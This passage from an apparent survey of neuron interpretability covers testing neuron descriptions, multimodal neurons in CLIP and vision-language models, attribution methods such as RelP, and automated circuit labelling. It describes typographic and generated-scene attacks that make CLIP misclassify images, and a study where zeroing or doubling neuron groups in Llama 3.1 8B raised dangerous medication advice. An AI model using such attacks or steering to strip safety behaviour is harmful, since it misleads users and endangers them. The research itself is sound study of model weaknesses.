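| Direct reading from the weights | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Logit changes under steering | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| Descriptions from one attempt, the weights and steering, joined together | 84.9 | 44.6 |

Ordinary descriptions of what activates a neuron are almost useless for predicting what happens when someone steers with it, given that guessing would pass the output test a third of the time. The descriptions by Choi and colleagues, in the second row, took more effort to produce but did hardly any better. Descriptions based on outputs did better but still failed more than half the time. On the input test, where an unrelated description should pass about half the time, they did surprisingly well, given that the methods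 that produce them never look at activating text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that combining the methods works best. This holds for learned features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, where the joined description passed the output test 66.9% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the best single method. For the Llama neurons, the joined description came close to the best score on each test but did not beat it, and its shortfall on the output test is within the margin of error.

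They suggest that units in feed-forward layers are harder to steer with because these layers change the residual stream only gradually. The treatment of signs may be another reason. The descriptions don't distinguish tokens that a unit promotes from those it suppresses, and an earlier version of the study describes steering each unit in both directions. For gated neurons, a separate description and output test for each sign would be fairer.

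Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 learned features in Gemma 2 2B. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement is probably lower among features in general.

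## Neurons in models that process images and text

In a model that handles both images and text, one neuron may respond to a photograph of something, a drawing of it and its written name. This could mean that the neuron represents the thing itself. But the neuron may also respond to other things loosely associated with it, and the model may make little use of the neuron.

### Person and region neurons in CLIP

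The best-known examples come from CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models. They concentrated on the mid-sized RN50x4, which has roughly 2,500 neurons in that layer. For each neuron, they examined images optimised to activate it, as well as the dataset images and English words that activated it most. They presented each word as an image because the encoder receives only pixels. CLIP had learned to read words in images, at least in the Latin alphabet.

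The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of people in the costume, comics and drawings of the character, spiders, and the written word "spider". A face neuron in an older image classifier, InceptionV1, responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. Goh and colleagues call a neuron multimodal if it responds both to pictures of a thing and to pictures of words. They were less interested in whether it also matches CLIP's separate text encoder, since CLIP is trained directly to produce that match.

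They classified 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. They sorted the neurons they understood into families, including people, regions, emotions, art styles, holidays and brands.

Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. To study the neuron across its whole range of activation, they collected about 650 images at evenly spaced levels and labelled them by hand without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Photographs of close associates, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated the neuron less strongly, and images with negative activations included rappers, video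 games and rainbow flags. The neuron's activation seems to follow how closely people associate something with Trump. Goh and colleagues point out that this sampling measures precision but gives little information about recall, because any pictures of Trump that don't activate the neuron would rarely be sampled from the huge number of images with activations near zero.

Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, and to local architecture, clothing, wildlife and faces. Many also respond to the matching part of an unlabelled world map. Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of neurons are regional. The regions range from the whole Northern Hemisphere to the West Coast of the United States. The general United States neuron is usually inactive when the West Coast neuron is active, so the label "United States" would mislead anyone who expected it to cover California.

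Labeling a neuron from only its strongest activations can mislead. One African region neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and its strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activation levels, which are much more common, it responds mostly to people of African descent. A label based on the top images would omit that the neuron responds mainly to people's appearance, the fact most important to someone checking the model for bias.

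The polysemantic neurons also differ from the usual kind, which respond to seemingly unrelated things. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, perhaps because their shared spelling first linked them and the neuron then came to respond to pictures of each. Goh and colleagues call such neurons conjoined, though they have not ruled out coincidence.

CLIP can recognise many things that have no neuron of their own. It represents most of the people it recognises through combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron, for instance, helps to represent Pence, and words for emotions also draw on several neurons each. OpenAI's researchers report that CLIP could often tell that their own photographs were taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. They found no San Francisco neuron, and the city did not break down neatly into neurons for ideas like "California"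 and "city". They suspect that the model stores it along a direction or in some more complicated shape. Failing to find a neuron for a concept is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the concept.

### Typographic attacks

Neuron 1330 responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so OpenAI calls it a finance neuron. If later steps in the model use the neuron's activation as evidence of a piggy bank, writing dollar signs across a photograph of a dog should make the model label the photograph a piggy bank. This sometimes works. Goh and colleagues named it a typographic attack. An attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, and handwriting on a piece of paper can be enough.

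To measure how often the attack works, the researchers wrote text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 test photographs. They counted an attack as successful only if the model switched to the intended class.

| Text | Intended class | Share of pixels covered | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
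| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The dollar signs are the most informative case, even though they succeed least often, because Goh and colleagues found the piggy bank attack by looking through neurons. Nobody would expect "$$$" to produce a piggy bank without knowing that one neuron responds to both. They found the "shark" attack by simply trying the names of classes, and it is unsurprising that a word can mislead a model that can read. The label "finance" therefore predicted a mistake on new images, which the label "piggy bank" would not have done. It also fits their view that these neurons represent topics more than objects. Activation of neuron 1330 indicates that something in the picture has to do with money, but a piggy bank and written dollar signs can't be distinguished in later steps from that activation alone.

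The attack is weaker evidence of how much neuron 1330 matters, because writing on a photograph changes the activations of many neurons. A better test would keep the dollar signs but hold neuron 1330 at its activation for the unmarked photograph. If the model still classified the dog as a piggy bank, other neurons would be causing the error.

### Effects that pass through attention

Some versions of CLIP use a transformer as the image encoder, and their neurons are harder to study. The encoder divides the image into patches, keeps a vector for each, and adds one extra vector called the class token. After the last layer, a matrix P converts the class token into the vector that CLIP compares with captions. A neuron has an activation at every patch, but it can affect the output directly only through what it adds to the class token.

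*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) explains why the two standard measurements fail for neurons in CLIP. The direct effects of whole MLP layers are almost the same for every image, so they can't account for differences between images. Ablation is also misleading, because many neurons carry the same information and later layers partly make up for the loss of any one.

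Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measure a route between these two. A neuron writes to the patches, later attention heads copy from the patches to the class token, and the class token becomes the output. Let aᵢ be the neuron's activation at position i and w its write-out vector. If a later head h gives position i an attention weight of αₕᵢ and transforms whatever it copies by a matrix Vₕ, the second-order effect is

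φ = Σₕ (Σᵢ αₕᵢ · aᵢ) · P Vₕ w

The first sum covers all heads in all later layers. The part in brackets depends on the image, while P Vₕ w depends only on the weights.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 4 and 1 at two patches and 0 at the class token, so its direct effect is zero. A later head gives these three positions attention weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the bracket is 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. A second head gives them weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so its bracket is 0.1 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. If P Vₕ w is (0.5, 0) for the first head and (0.5, −0.5) for the second, the total is 2.2 × (0.5, 0) + 1.2 × (0.5, −0.5) = (1.7, −0.6). If the caption "snow" has the vector (1, 0), the neuron adds 1.7 to the image's dot product with "snow" through these two heads.

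In a 12-layer CLIP model, these effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the greatest direct influence on the output. Each neuron had a substantial effect on fewer than 2% of images. Approximating each neuron's effect with a single direction preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy at classifying photographs, even though a neuron could in principle push the output in a different direction for every image.

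Gandelsman and colleagues also replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages, which reduced accuracy to 29.6%. When they replaced the neurons' activations with averages instead, accuracy was 52.3%. Removing the activations removes every effect of the neurons, including the second-order one, but it does less damage because later layers can react to the missing activations and compensate. The second-order effect is a good guide to what a neuron contributes along this route, but it overstates how much the final answer depends on the neuron.

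Each neuron's direction lies in the space that images share with captions, so it can also be written as a weighted sum of caption vectors. One neuron's top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its strongest images showed boats and cars. Another neuron's top words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". These four-word lists are only partial descriptions, since it took about 128 texts per neuron to come close to the original accuracy.

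Gandelsman and colleagues tested the descriptions with an attack that uses objects rather than writing in the image. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, they found words that important neurons associate with deer, had a language model work them into scenes containing a dog, and generated images of those scenes. On average, 22.7 of 100 images fooled CLIP, compared with 3.3 when words were chosen only because their vectors pointed towards "deer" and away from "dog", and 0.3 when words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the method succeeded only 5 to 8 times in 100, though it still had the highest average for each pair. The descriptions capture real weaknesses, but most of the predicted mistakes did not happen. This may be partly because the method ignores how neurons affect one another and how they change where later heads attend.

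### Neurons that turn images into words

CLIP learned from images and captions together, so it could be expected to develop neurons that respond to both. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied a system whose language model, GPT-J, had learned only from text and whose image encoder, BEIT, had learned only from images. A single matrix, trained on captioned images, converted BEIT's output into 196 vectors that GPT-J received in place of words. The combined system could write reasonable captions.

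To find the neurons responsible for a caption, Schwettmann and colleagues took the first noun in it and scored every neuron in GPT-J by

g = z · ∂y/∂z

where z is the neuron's value at the last image position, before the nonlinearity, and y is the noun's logit. If z is 3 and each extra unit of z raises the logit by 0.2, the score is 0.6. This is a quick estimate of what the neuron contributes compared with a value of zero. They then read the top neurons' write-out vectors through the output matrix, as for any language model. One neuron in layer 14 responded to horses in photographs and promoted "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the high-scoring neurons had lists made up mostly of English words.

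The words scored 23.4 for how well they fitted the images, almost as high as the system's own captions (23.6), while words from neurons paired with the wrong image scored 21.7. This result is partly to be expected, because a neuron that raises the logit of "horse" will tend to promote words about horses, and those words will fit any image that the system has captioned correctly. Where the neurons were active within the images is better evidence. For 12 kinds of object, the patches where these neurons were most active matched the object's outline better than those of random neurons in the same layers.

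Schwettmann and colleagues then set neurons to zero in order of their scores. Removing the top 6,400 reduced the probability of the noun by 80% on average and changed what the captions said, while removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. The top 6,400 are only 1.4% of GPT-J's neurons, but far more than one per concept. As with knowledge neurons, equally active neurons with low scores would have been a stricter control than random ones.

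They conclude that the image is translated into text inside the language model. The words nearest to the vectors that entered GPT-J fitted the image no better than words near random vectors, so the matrix doesn't turn a picture of a horse into something close to the word "horse". The vectors must still carry the information, because GPT-J receives the image only through them. As with Lee and colleagues' dog on the grass, GPT-J's horse neuron may help to name horses more than to recognise them.

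### Visual, textual and multimodal neurons

More recent studies try to sort all of a model's neurons by the kind of input they handle. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, did this for the 352,256 neurons of LLaVA 1.5 7B, the language model with CLIP's encoder attached. They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model, kept the 50 samples that activated each neuron most, and rescaled the neuron's activations to run from 0 to 10. A sample counted as visual if the activation exceeded 2 on more than four image tokens, textual if it exceeded 3 on more than two text tokens, multimodal if both were true, and unknown if neither was.

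By this rule, 14.2% of neurons were textual in more than 80% of their samples, 5.4% were visual in that share, 5.5% multimodal and 5.7% unknown. The other 69% or so had no clear type, so the categories fit the ends of a continuum better than the typical neuron. Among the clear cases, visual and textual neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and multimodal ones in the late layers. One multimodal neuron responded to image patches showing doughnuts and to the word itself. Another responded to zebras in the image and to "walking", "running" and "standing" in the text.

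GPT-4o wrote descriptions of these neurons, and Xu and colleagues scored the descriptions by simulating activations, using an image segmentation model in place of the simulator for images. The average scores were 0.24 for textual and multimodal neurons and 0.16 for visual ones. These scores are low, even though Xu and colleagues had selected neurons with a clear type and tested the descriptions on strongly activating samples.

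The only causal test concerned the unknown neurons. Removing the 14.6% of neurons that seemed most likely to be unknown cut accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 58.9%, while removing the same number at random cut it to 54.3%. These weakly active neurons therefore matter less than average but still contribute to accuracy. The test did not examine whether visual neurons are needed for processing images or textual neurons for processing language.

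Xu and colleagues' finding that multimodal neurons are concentrated in late layers agrees with evidence about concept vectors, which are directions built from many examples of a concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) compared vectors built from image tokens with vectors built from text. The text vector nearest to an image vector was for the same concept in 4% of cases at layer 13, 33% at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53. Similar directions may not be interchangeable, however, since the model never reported seeing the concept or thinking of it when the experimenters added text vectors at the image positions. Schwettmann and colleagues found most of their neurons much earlier, in layers 5 to 10 of 28. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding, because a neuron can turn image patches into words without responding to those words in text.

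Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, ranked neurons by their contribution to an answer instead of by activation alone. They asked about the same fact by naming a person or object in text, by showing a picture and asking about "the person in the photo", and by giving both the picture and the name. For each version, they multiplied every neuron's activation at the last position by its direct effect on the relevant token's logit and kept the highest-scoring neurons. In InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, the overlap between the top 1,000 neurons for the text and picture versions was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the overlap between the picture version and the version with both was 0.93. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between text and picture was about 0.3.

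They conclude that the model stores knowledge of the same thing in separate pathways for text and images. As evidence, they show that an existing method for editing facts through neurons worked in InstructBLIP for 86% of questions with a picture but only 68% of text-only questions. Their own method, which edits the write-out vectors of both sets of neurons, worked for 92% and 96%, respectively.

Their results at the halfway stage suggest that the pathways are not fully separate. After they had edited only the picture neurons, using only picture questions, InstructBLIP also gave the new answer to 87% of the text questions, and LLaVA to 64%. If the two sets of neurons held separate copies of a fact, editing one should have left the other mostly unchanged. When they edited the text neurons first, the change carried over less well, to 61% of the questions with both picture and name in InstructBLIP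 and 26% in LLaVA, so the pathways do differ. The lack of overlap between the two sets may also come partly from the presence of an image, which changes activations throughout the model. A text question with an irrelevant picture would be a useful control.

In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for units whose removal noticeably changed the output on every one of a set of mathematics problems. They found that 4,703 of 6,312 such units were common to Qwen2.5-Math, a text model, and Qwen2.5-VL, which takes images. Cui and colleagues count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, and most of the shared units were not neurons in the usual sense. They were concentrated in the part of attention that determines which tokens to attend to. The two models have closely related language backbones, which makes the overlap less surprising.

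Switching off the shared units reduced accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, to exactly 0.0 in three models. Switching off the same number of random units did much less damage. Cui and colleagues take this as proof that the shared units are necessary for reasoning and specific to it. The units may be necessary, but a score of zero is weak evidence that they are specific to reasoning. A model that had lost only its ability to reason should still guess some answers correctly, so these models more likely could no longer produce usable text. Cui and colleagues had also selected the units whose removal changes the output most, so removing all of them together would probably cause a collapse on any task.

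The clearest comparison between activity and importance is by Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*. They ranked the neurons of two models in several ways, suppressed the top 1% of each ranking, and measured how much performance fell. Their own ranking takes three steps:

1. Replace the output of each attention head with the average of the other heads in its layer, and keep the 25 or 30 heads whose replacement hurts the task most.
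2. For each neuron, calculate its direct contribution to the correct answer.
3. Replace each of the chosen heads again and measure how much that contribution falls.

A neuron therefore ranks highly if it relies on information from the important heads to promote the right answer. The table gives the fall in accuracy on questions about images, as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Ranking | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
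|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| How often the neuron is active | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| Average activation | 6.8 | 22.1 |
| Entropy of the activation rate | 3.2 | −2.4 |
| Direct effect on the answer | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| Gradient-based attribution | 20.8 | 24.5 |
| Contribution that depends on important heads | 27.3 | 36.5 |

Rankings based on activation find some important neurons, but unreliably. When Wang and colleagues suppressed the neurons picked by one of these rankings, Qwen2.5-VL improved slightly. The comparison favours the methods in the last three rows, because they use the correct answers and the activation rankings don't. But using the correct answers isn't enough, as the poor results for direct effects show. The method also did far worse when Wang and colleagues left out the heads or chose them at random.

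Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on reading text in images, captioning, and matching images to captions, and their ranking did best on all of them. The results for reading text need checking because all three activation rankings have identical scores, to two decimal places, in both models, which looks like a copying error. The other tasks support the same conclusion. Activity on image tokens is a fair reason to call a neuron visual when describing its inputs, but not a good reason to expect the model to do worse on visual tasks without it.

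### Labels from open vocabularies and experiments

Network Dissection could label an image neuron only with concepts that someone had marked in its dataset. CLIP-Dissect avoids this limit by using CLIP, which can score any phrase against any image. It takes a list of phrases, uses CLIP to score each one against a large set of images, and labels a neuron with the phrase whose scores best match the neuron's activations. The images need no annotations, and the list can contain thousands of common words. However, CLIP's biases can affect the labels. If CLIP scores a photograph of a dog with "pizza" written on it as a picture of pizza, CLIP-Dissect may give the label "pizza" to a neuron that responds to such photographs.

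MAIA replaces the fixed procedure with an agent. A multimodal model chooses from a set of tools, runs an experiment on a neuron, examines the result and decides what to try next. The agent can look for evidence against its first guess, as a careful researcher would, instead of only summarising the images that activate the neuron most.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, add a fixed test at the end of the process. They first set aside neurons whose strongest activations do not stand out from their typical ones, because such neurons may have no clear function. For each remaining neuron, they take the 20 images with the highest activations, crop each to the most active region and sort the crops into groups. CLIP then selects two phrases for each group from a list. An image generator creates new pictures from each phrase, and the phrase passes if enough of these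 pictures strongly activate the neuron.

One neuron in a small classifier had two candidate labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Of the pictures generated from the first label, 26% activated the neuron, compared with 98% for the second. Across the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a larger classifier, an average of 86% of the pictures generated from Ji and colleagues' labels activated the labeled neuron, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect's labels and 45% for Network Dissection's.

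These figures probably overstate the improvement. Ji and colleagues use the test to remove bad labels and then report the score on that same test, which partly guarantees a high result. The final layer allows a more neutral comparison, because each neuron there stands for a known class and the correct label is available. In that layer, CLIP-Dissect and the new method were practically tied.

The test is still useful because it catches labels that fit the top images by accident. But like the AUC, it doesn't detect labels that are too narrow, such as "poodles" for a neuron that responds to all dogs. A picture of a curly coat usually includes the animal too, so even a result of 98% doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the curls or to the dog. A photograph edited to give the same dog a smooth coat would help separate the two, as would a picture of a curly-haired sheep.

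## Tracing a neuron back to the neurons that drive it

Top-activating examples show what a neuron responds to, but not how the model gets from the input to the response. A neuron for rain might depend on an earlier neuron for clouds, on one for weather reports, or directly on the word "rain". To find out, researchers trace the neuron's activation back through the network:

1. Choose a neuron, a text, and a token in the text at which the neuron is active.
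2. Score the neurons in earlier layers by how much they contribute to that activation.
3. Keep the strongest ones.
4. Describe each of them, for example from its top-activating examples.
5. Repeat from step 2 for each neuron kept, until the trail reaches the input tokens or the contributions become negligible.
6. Change the upstream neurons and check that the target responds as the scores predict.

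Keeping the five strongest drivers of each neuron gives up to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 neurons after three steps, although some will be repeats. If the neurons kept at each step account for 60% of the activation, those three steps back account for only about 22% of the target's activation. An explanation based on the strongest neurons can therefore be accurate at every step and still leave out most of what drives the target.

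The methods differ mainly in step 2.

### A score from the weights alone

The simplest score is the dot product of the upstream neuron's write-out vector and the target's read-in vector:

weight score = w(upstream) · r(target)

This is how much one unit of the upstream neuron's activation changes the target's input, if nothing alters the residual stream between the two neurons. Suppose a rain neuron has the read-in vector (1, 2, 0), and two earlier neurons write to the stream.

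| Upstream neuron | Write-out vector | Weight score | Activation on this text | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | (1, 1, 0) | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weather reports | (2, −0.5, 1) | 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 | 4 | 4 |

The cloud neuron's connection is three times as strong as the weather-report neuron's, based on weights alone. But the cloud neuron is hardly active on this text, and the weather-report neuron contributes almost seven times as much.

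Bills and colleagues published such scores for GPT-2 XL along with their neuron descriptions. Their scores also multiply each coordinate by a learned scaling factor that the model applies just before the target reads the stream. A gated neuron needs two scores for each upstream neuron, one for the gate and one for the value it multiplies.

Weight scores can be computed without any text, and they describe the model in general instead of its behaviour on one prompt. However, they leave out the upstream neuron's activation and the rescaling of the residual stream before each layer. If other components make the stream twice as long, the rescaling shrinks a contribution of 4 to 2. The scores also leave out the effect of neurons in the layers between, which can pass the signal on or cancel it.

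The most serious omission is attention. The dot product assumes that both neurons are active at the same token. If the weather-report neuron is active on "forecast" and the rain neuron on a word ten tokens later, an attention head has to carry the signal between them, and it transforms the signal in the process. Two neurons with a weight score of zero can therefore have a strong connection. Connections across tokens are common. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, according to *ADAG*, the eight preceding tokens are enough to explain a typical neuron's strongest activations only in the first three layers. The first-layer neuron that contributes most to the correct next token is at an earlier token more than half the time.

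### A score for a particular input

The most direct way to measure a contribution is to change one upstream neuron, run the model again and see what happens to the target. A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons at every token, so doing this for all of them is impractical. Activation times gradient, the kind of estimate that Schwettmann and colleagues used for captions, takes a single backward pass for all the neurons. If a is an upstream neuron's activation and y is the quantity to explain, such as a logit or another neuron's activation, then

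attribution = a · ∂y/∂a

This assumes that the gradient stays the same as the activation falls to zero, which is often badly wrong in a deep network.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong gradient estimates can be. They used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Anna". The other prompt in each pair swapped the names. They replaced activations from one prompt with those from the other and compared the real change in the output with the estimated change. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, ordinary gradient estimates had almost no correlation with the real changes (0.006), while estimates from their own method, RelP, had a correlation of 0.956. These figures are for whole layers at each token, not single neurons.

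RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as multipliers fixed at their values on this input. This changes how the gradient is calculated but leaves the model's activations and output exactly the same. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, were the first to apply it to individual neurons and the connections between them. For a model like Llama, the rules are as follows.

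| Operation | Normal calculation | Treatment in RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides the residual stream by its size | Holds the size fixed |
| Swish | Multiplies the gate value g by 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) | Holds the second factor fixed |
| Attention | Adds up information from other tokens, weighted by attention | Holds the attention weights fixed |
| Gated product | Multiplies the gate by the neuron's other input, u | Halves the gradient |

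The halving looks odd but has a simple reason. Suppose a gated neuron has g = 2 and u = 3. The fixed factor is 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Say that upstream neuron A supplies 1.5 of g and 1 of u, and neuron B supplies the remaining 0.5 and 2. Without halving, their attributions are

- A: 0.88 × (1.5 × 3 + 2 × 1) = 5.72
- B: 0.88 × (0.5 × 3 + 2 × 2) = 4.84

These add up to 10.56, twice the activation, because the calculation counts it once through the gate and once through u. Halving them gives 2.86 for A and 2.42 for B, which add up to the activation of 5.28. Without the halving, the total would double every time a path passed through a gated layer.

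RelP also takes less computation than integrated gradients, the method used to search for knowledge neurons. Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes for integrated gradients and one for RelP.

An attribution divides up the credit for an activation, which isn't the same as predicting what would happen if an upstream neuron were removed. In the example, removing B leaves g = 1.5 and u = 1, and the target's activation falls by about 4.1, not 2.42. Removing A makes it fall by about 4.7. The two drops add up to far more than the activation itself because each neuron does little without the other. RelP ranks A and B correctly here but underestimates the effect of removing each. This is one reason the procedure needs its last step.

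Holding parts of the model fixed also hides some neurons' effects. RelP holds the attention weights and the size of the residual stream fixed, so it would give little or no credit to a neuron that switches off an attention head, or to an entropy neuron.

An inactive neuron also gets a score of zero, since its activation is zero, even if the target is active only because that neuron is inactive. A comparison prompt can help. To explain a plural verb, for example, Arora and colleagues multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on "The parents" and "The parent". A neuron that is inactive on the first prompt and active on the second can then get a large score. Most real text has no natural comparison prompt, so for such text they compare the activation with zero.

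### Connections between neurons

The same formula gives the strength of a connection, or edge. For an upstream neuron s and a target t,

edge(s → t) = a(s) · ∂a(t)/∂a(s)

with the gradient taken under RelP's rules. In the example above, the edge from A is 2.86 and the edge from B is 2.42.

Edges into different targets are hard to compare, because an edge of 2 may matter a great deal in one place and not at all in another. Arora and colleagues therefore convert each edge into a share of the target's activation and multiply it by the target's own attribution to the output:

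flow(s → t) = edge(s → t) / a(t) · attribution(t)

If the target contributes 3 to the logit of "umbrella", the flow from A is 2.86 / 5.28 × 3, or about 1.6, and the flow from B is about 1.4. Dividing by the activation also gives a positive share to an upstream neuron that makes a negative activation more negative.

An upstream neuron s can influence the target neuron t directly or through other neurons. Suppose s has an activation of 2, and each unit of s raises t by 0.5 directly. Each unit of s also raises m, a neuron in a layer between them, by 1, and each unit of m raises t by 1. The direct effect of s on t is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The effect through m is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, so the total effect is 3.

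The ordinary gradient follows every path from s to t and gives the total effect. To get the direct effect, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at all the feed-forward layers between s and t, which treats the neurons there as constants. A direct path therefore avoids other neurons but may still pass through attention heads.

The total effect is appropriate for asking whether s matters to t at all. The direct effect is better for drawing a diagram, because a diagram of total effects would count the path through m twice, once in the connection from m to t and again in the connection from s to t.

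### Testing a traced circuit

A diagram of neurons and connections is a hypothesis about which parts of the model matter. Two measures test it by ablation. Let M be the score of the full model on some task, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". Let E be the score with all the candidate neurons set to their averages, C the score with only the circuit left intact, and R the score with only the circuit set to its averages and the rest intact. Then

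- faithfulness = (C − E) / (M − E)
- completeness = (R − E) / (M − E)

If M is 4, E is 0.5, C is 3.3 and R is 0.85, faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8 and completeness is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1. The circuit alone reproduces 80% of the behaviour, and the model without the circuit reproduces 10%.

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite its name, completeness is better when it is lower. It is useful to measure because models often have redundant components. If two groups of neurons can each produce the correct verb, a circuit containing just one of them may have a faithfulness close to 1, and only the completeness will show that the other group is missing.

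Arora and colleagues used RelP scores to choose about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and came close to perfect values on both measures for verb agreement. This is strong evidence that RelP finds neurons that matter, because they ran the ablations on the original model, with sentences they hadn't used to choose the neurons. But the task is simple, and the sentences follow four templates.

RelP's advantage over ordinary gradients also depends on what it scores. On a benchmark for tracing circuits of whole attention heads and layers, error is the average distance of a circuit's faithfulness from 1 over a range of circuit sizes. For Llama 3.1, RelP and a method based on ordinary gradients both had an error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for a random choice. Ordinary gradients therefore don't perform as badly on every model and task as they did in GPT-2 Large.

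The evidence for individual connections is weaker. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, calculated the flow between each pair, and kept only the largest flows. They then dropped any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections. With about 100,000 connections left, the circuit still had a faithfulness of over 80%. Direct effects worked better than total effects or integrated gradients. They describe 100,000 as 10% of the possible connections, but 1,000 neurons form at most about 500,000 pairs, so the share should be at least about 20%.

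Either way, no one could read a diagram with 100,000 connections. The test also measures connections only indirectly. It sets neurons to their averages, so discarding a connection seems to change the result only if that makes a neuron drop out. The test therefore shows that the flows are useful for deciding which neurons belong in the circuit, but not that B drives the target as strongly as its flow suggests. To test that, an experimenter would have to change B, hold the neurons between B and the target at their original activations, and measure how much the target changes.

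### Describing circuits automatically

Even after strict filtering, the circuit for a single question about the capital of the state containing Dallas had 257 neurons. Reading the descriptions of that many neurons and sorting them into groups takes an expert a long time, and the expert's expectations can easily influence the result. In *ADAG*, the same four researchers automate the work in four steps:

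1. **Trace.** For each prompt in a set, use RelP to find the neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens.
2. **Profile.** For each neuron, calculate how much of its activation comes from each input token and how much it adds to each of the five logits.
3. **Group.** Put neurons with similar profiles together.
4. **Describe.** Have a language model write one description of a group's inputs and another of its outputs, and score both by simulation, with the profiles in place of activations. A further model turns the best descriptions into a short label.

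Unlike a list of top-activating examples, a profile shows where an activation comes from as well as where it occurs. For example, a neuron might be active on the last word of a question because of a city name ten tokens earlier. Its top-activating examples would highlight the last word, while its profile would highlight the city.

For two neurons to end up in the same group, they need similar inputs and similar effects. On each prompt where both appear, the method calculates the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles, turns negative values into zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

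similarity = 2 × input × output / (input + output)

With an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. If the effects are opposite, the similarity is zero. This prevents a neuron that promotes "Austin" from being grouped with one that responds to the same words but suppresses "Austin". In a test with 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with about 10% for K-means, a standard clustering method. The groups were not very distinct, though. They averaged 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group. A researcher also has to choose the number of groups in advance.

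For neurons in later layers, the profiles also usually cover less than half of the attribution, because most of it goes to the special token at the start of the text, which the researchers leave out. They suspect that this token's share merely reflects idle attention heads, which is a reasonable guess.

To test the descriptions alone, the researchers used eight groups of neurons that people had already assembled by hand. A human expert and the language model described them from the same information. For inputs, the human descriptions averaged 0.78 and the automatic ones 0.77. For outputs, the human descriptions averaged 0.65 and the automatic ones 0.81. But the automatic scores are the best of 20 attempts, so the near tie on inputs may overstate how well the language model does.

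One test used a prompt that sometimes causes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice to a hurried user who has lost track of their pills. The researchers traced circuits for about 150 variants of the prompt, divided the neurons into 20 groups, and then zeroed or doubled each group's activations on the original prompt. A language model judged 28% of the responses harmful when no activations were changed. The table shows the percentage judged harmful when each of five groups was changed.

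| Label of the group | Neurons | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The top two rows are impressive. Only 13 neurons, which respond to the word "pills", seem to account for much of the model's caution, although without them 21% of the responses were incoherent, compared with 5% normally. The 23 neurons in the next row respond to "ridiculous", the user's word for the model's earlier advice. Across the variants, each group's attribution also correlated with the rate of harmful advice.

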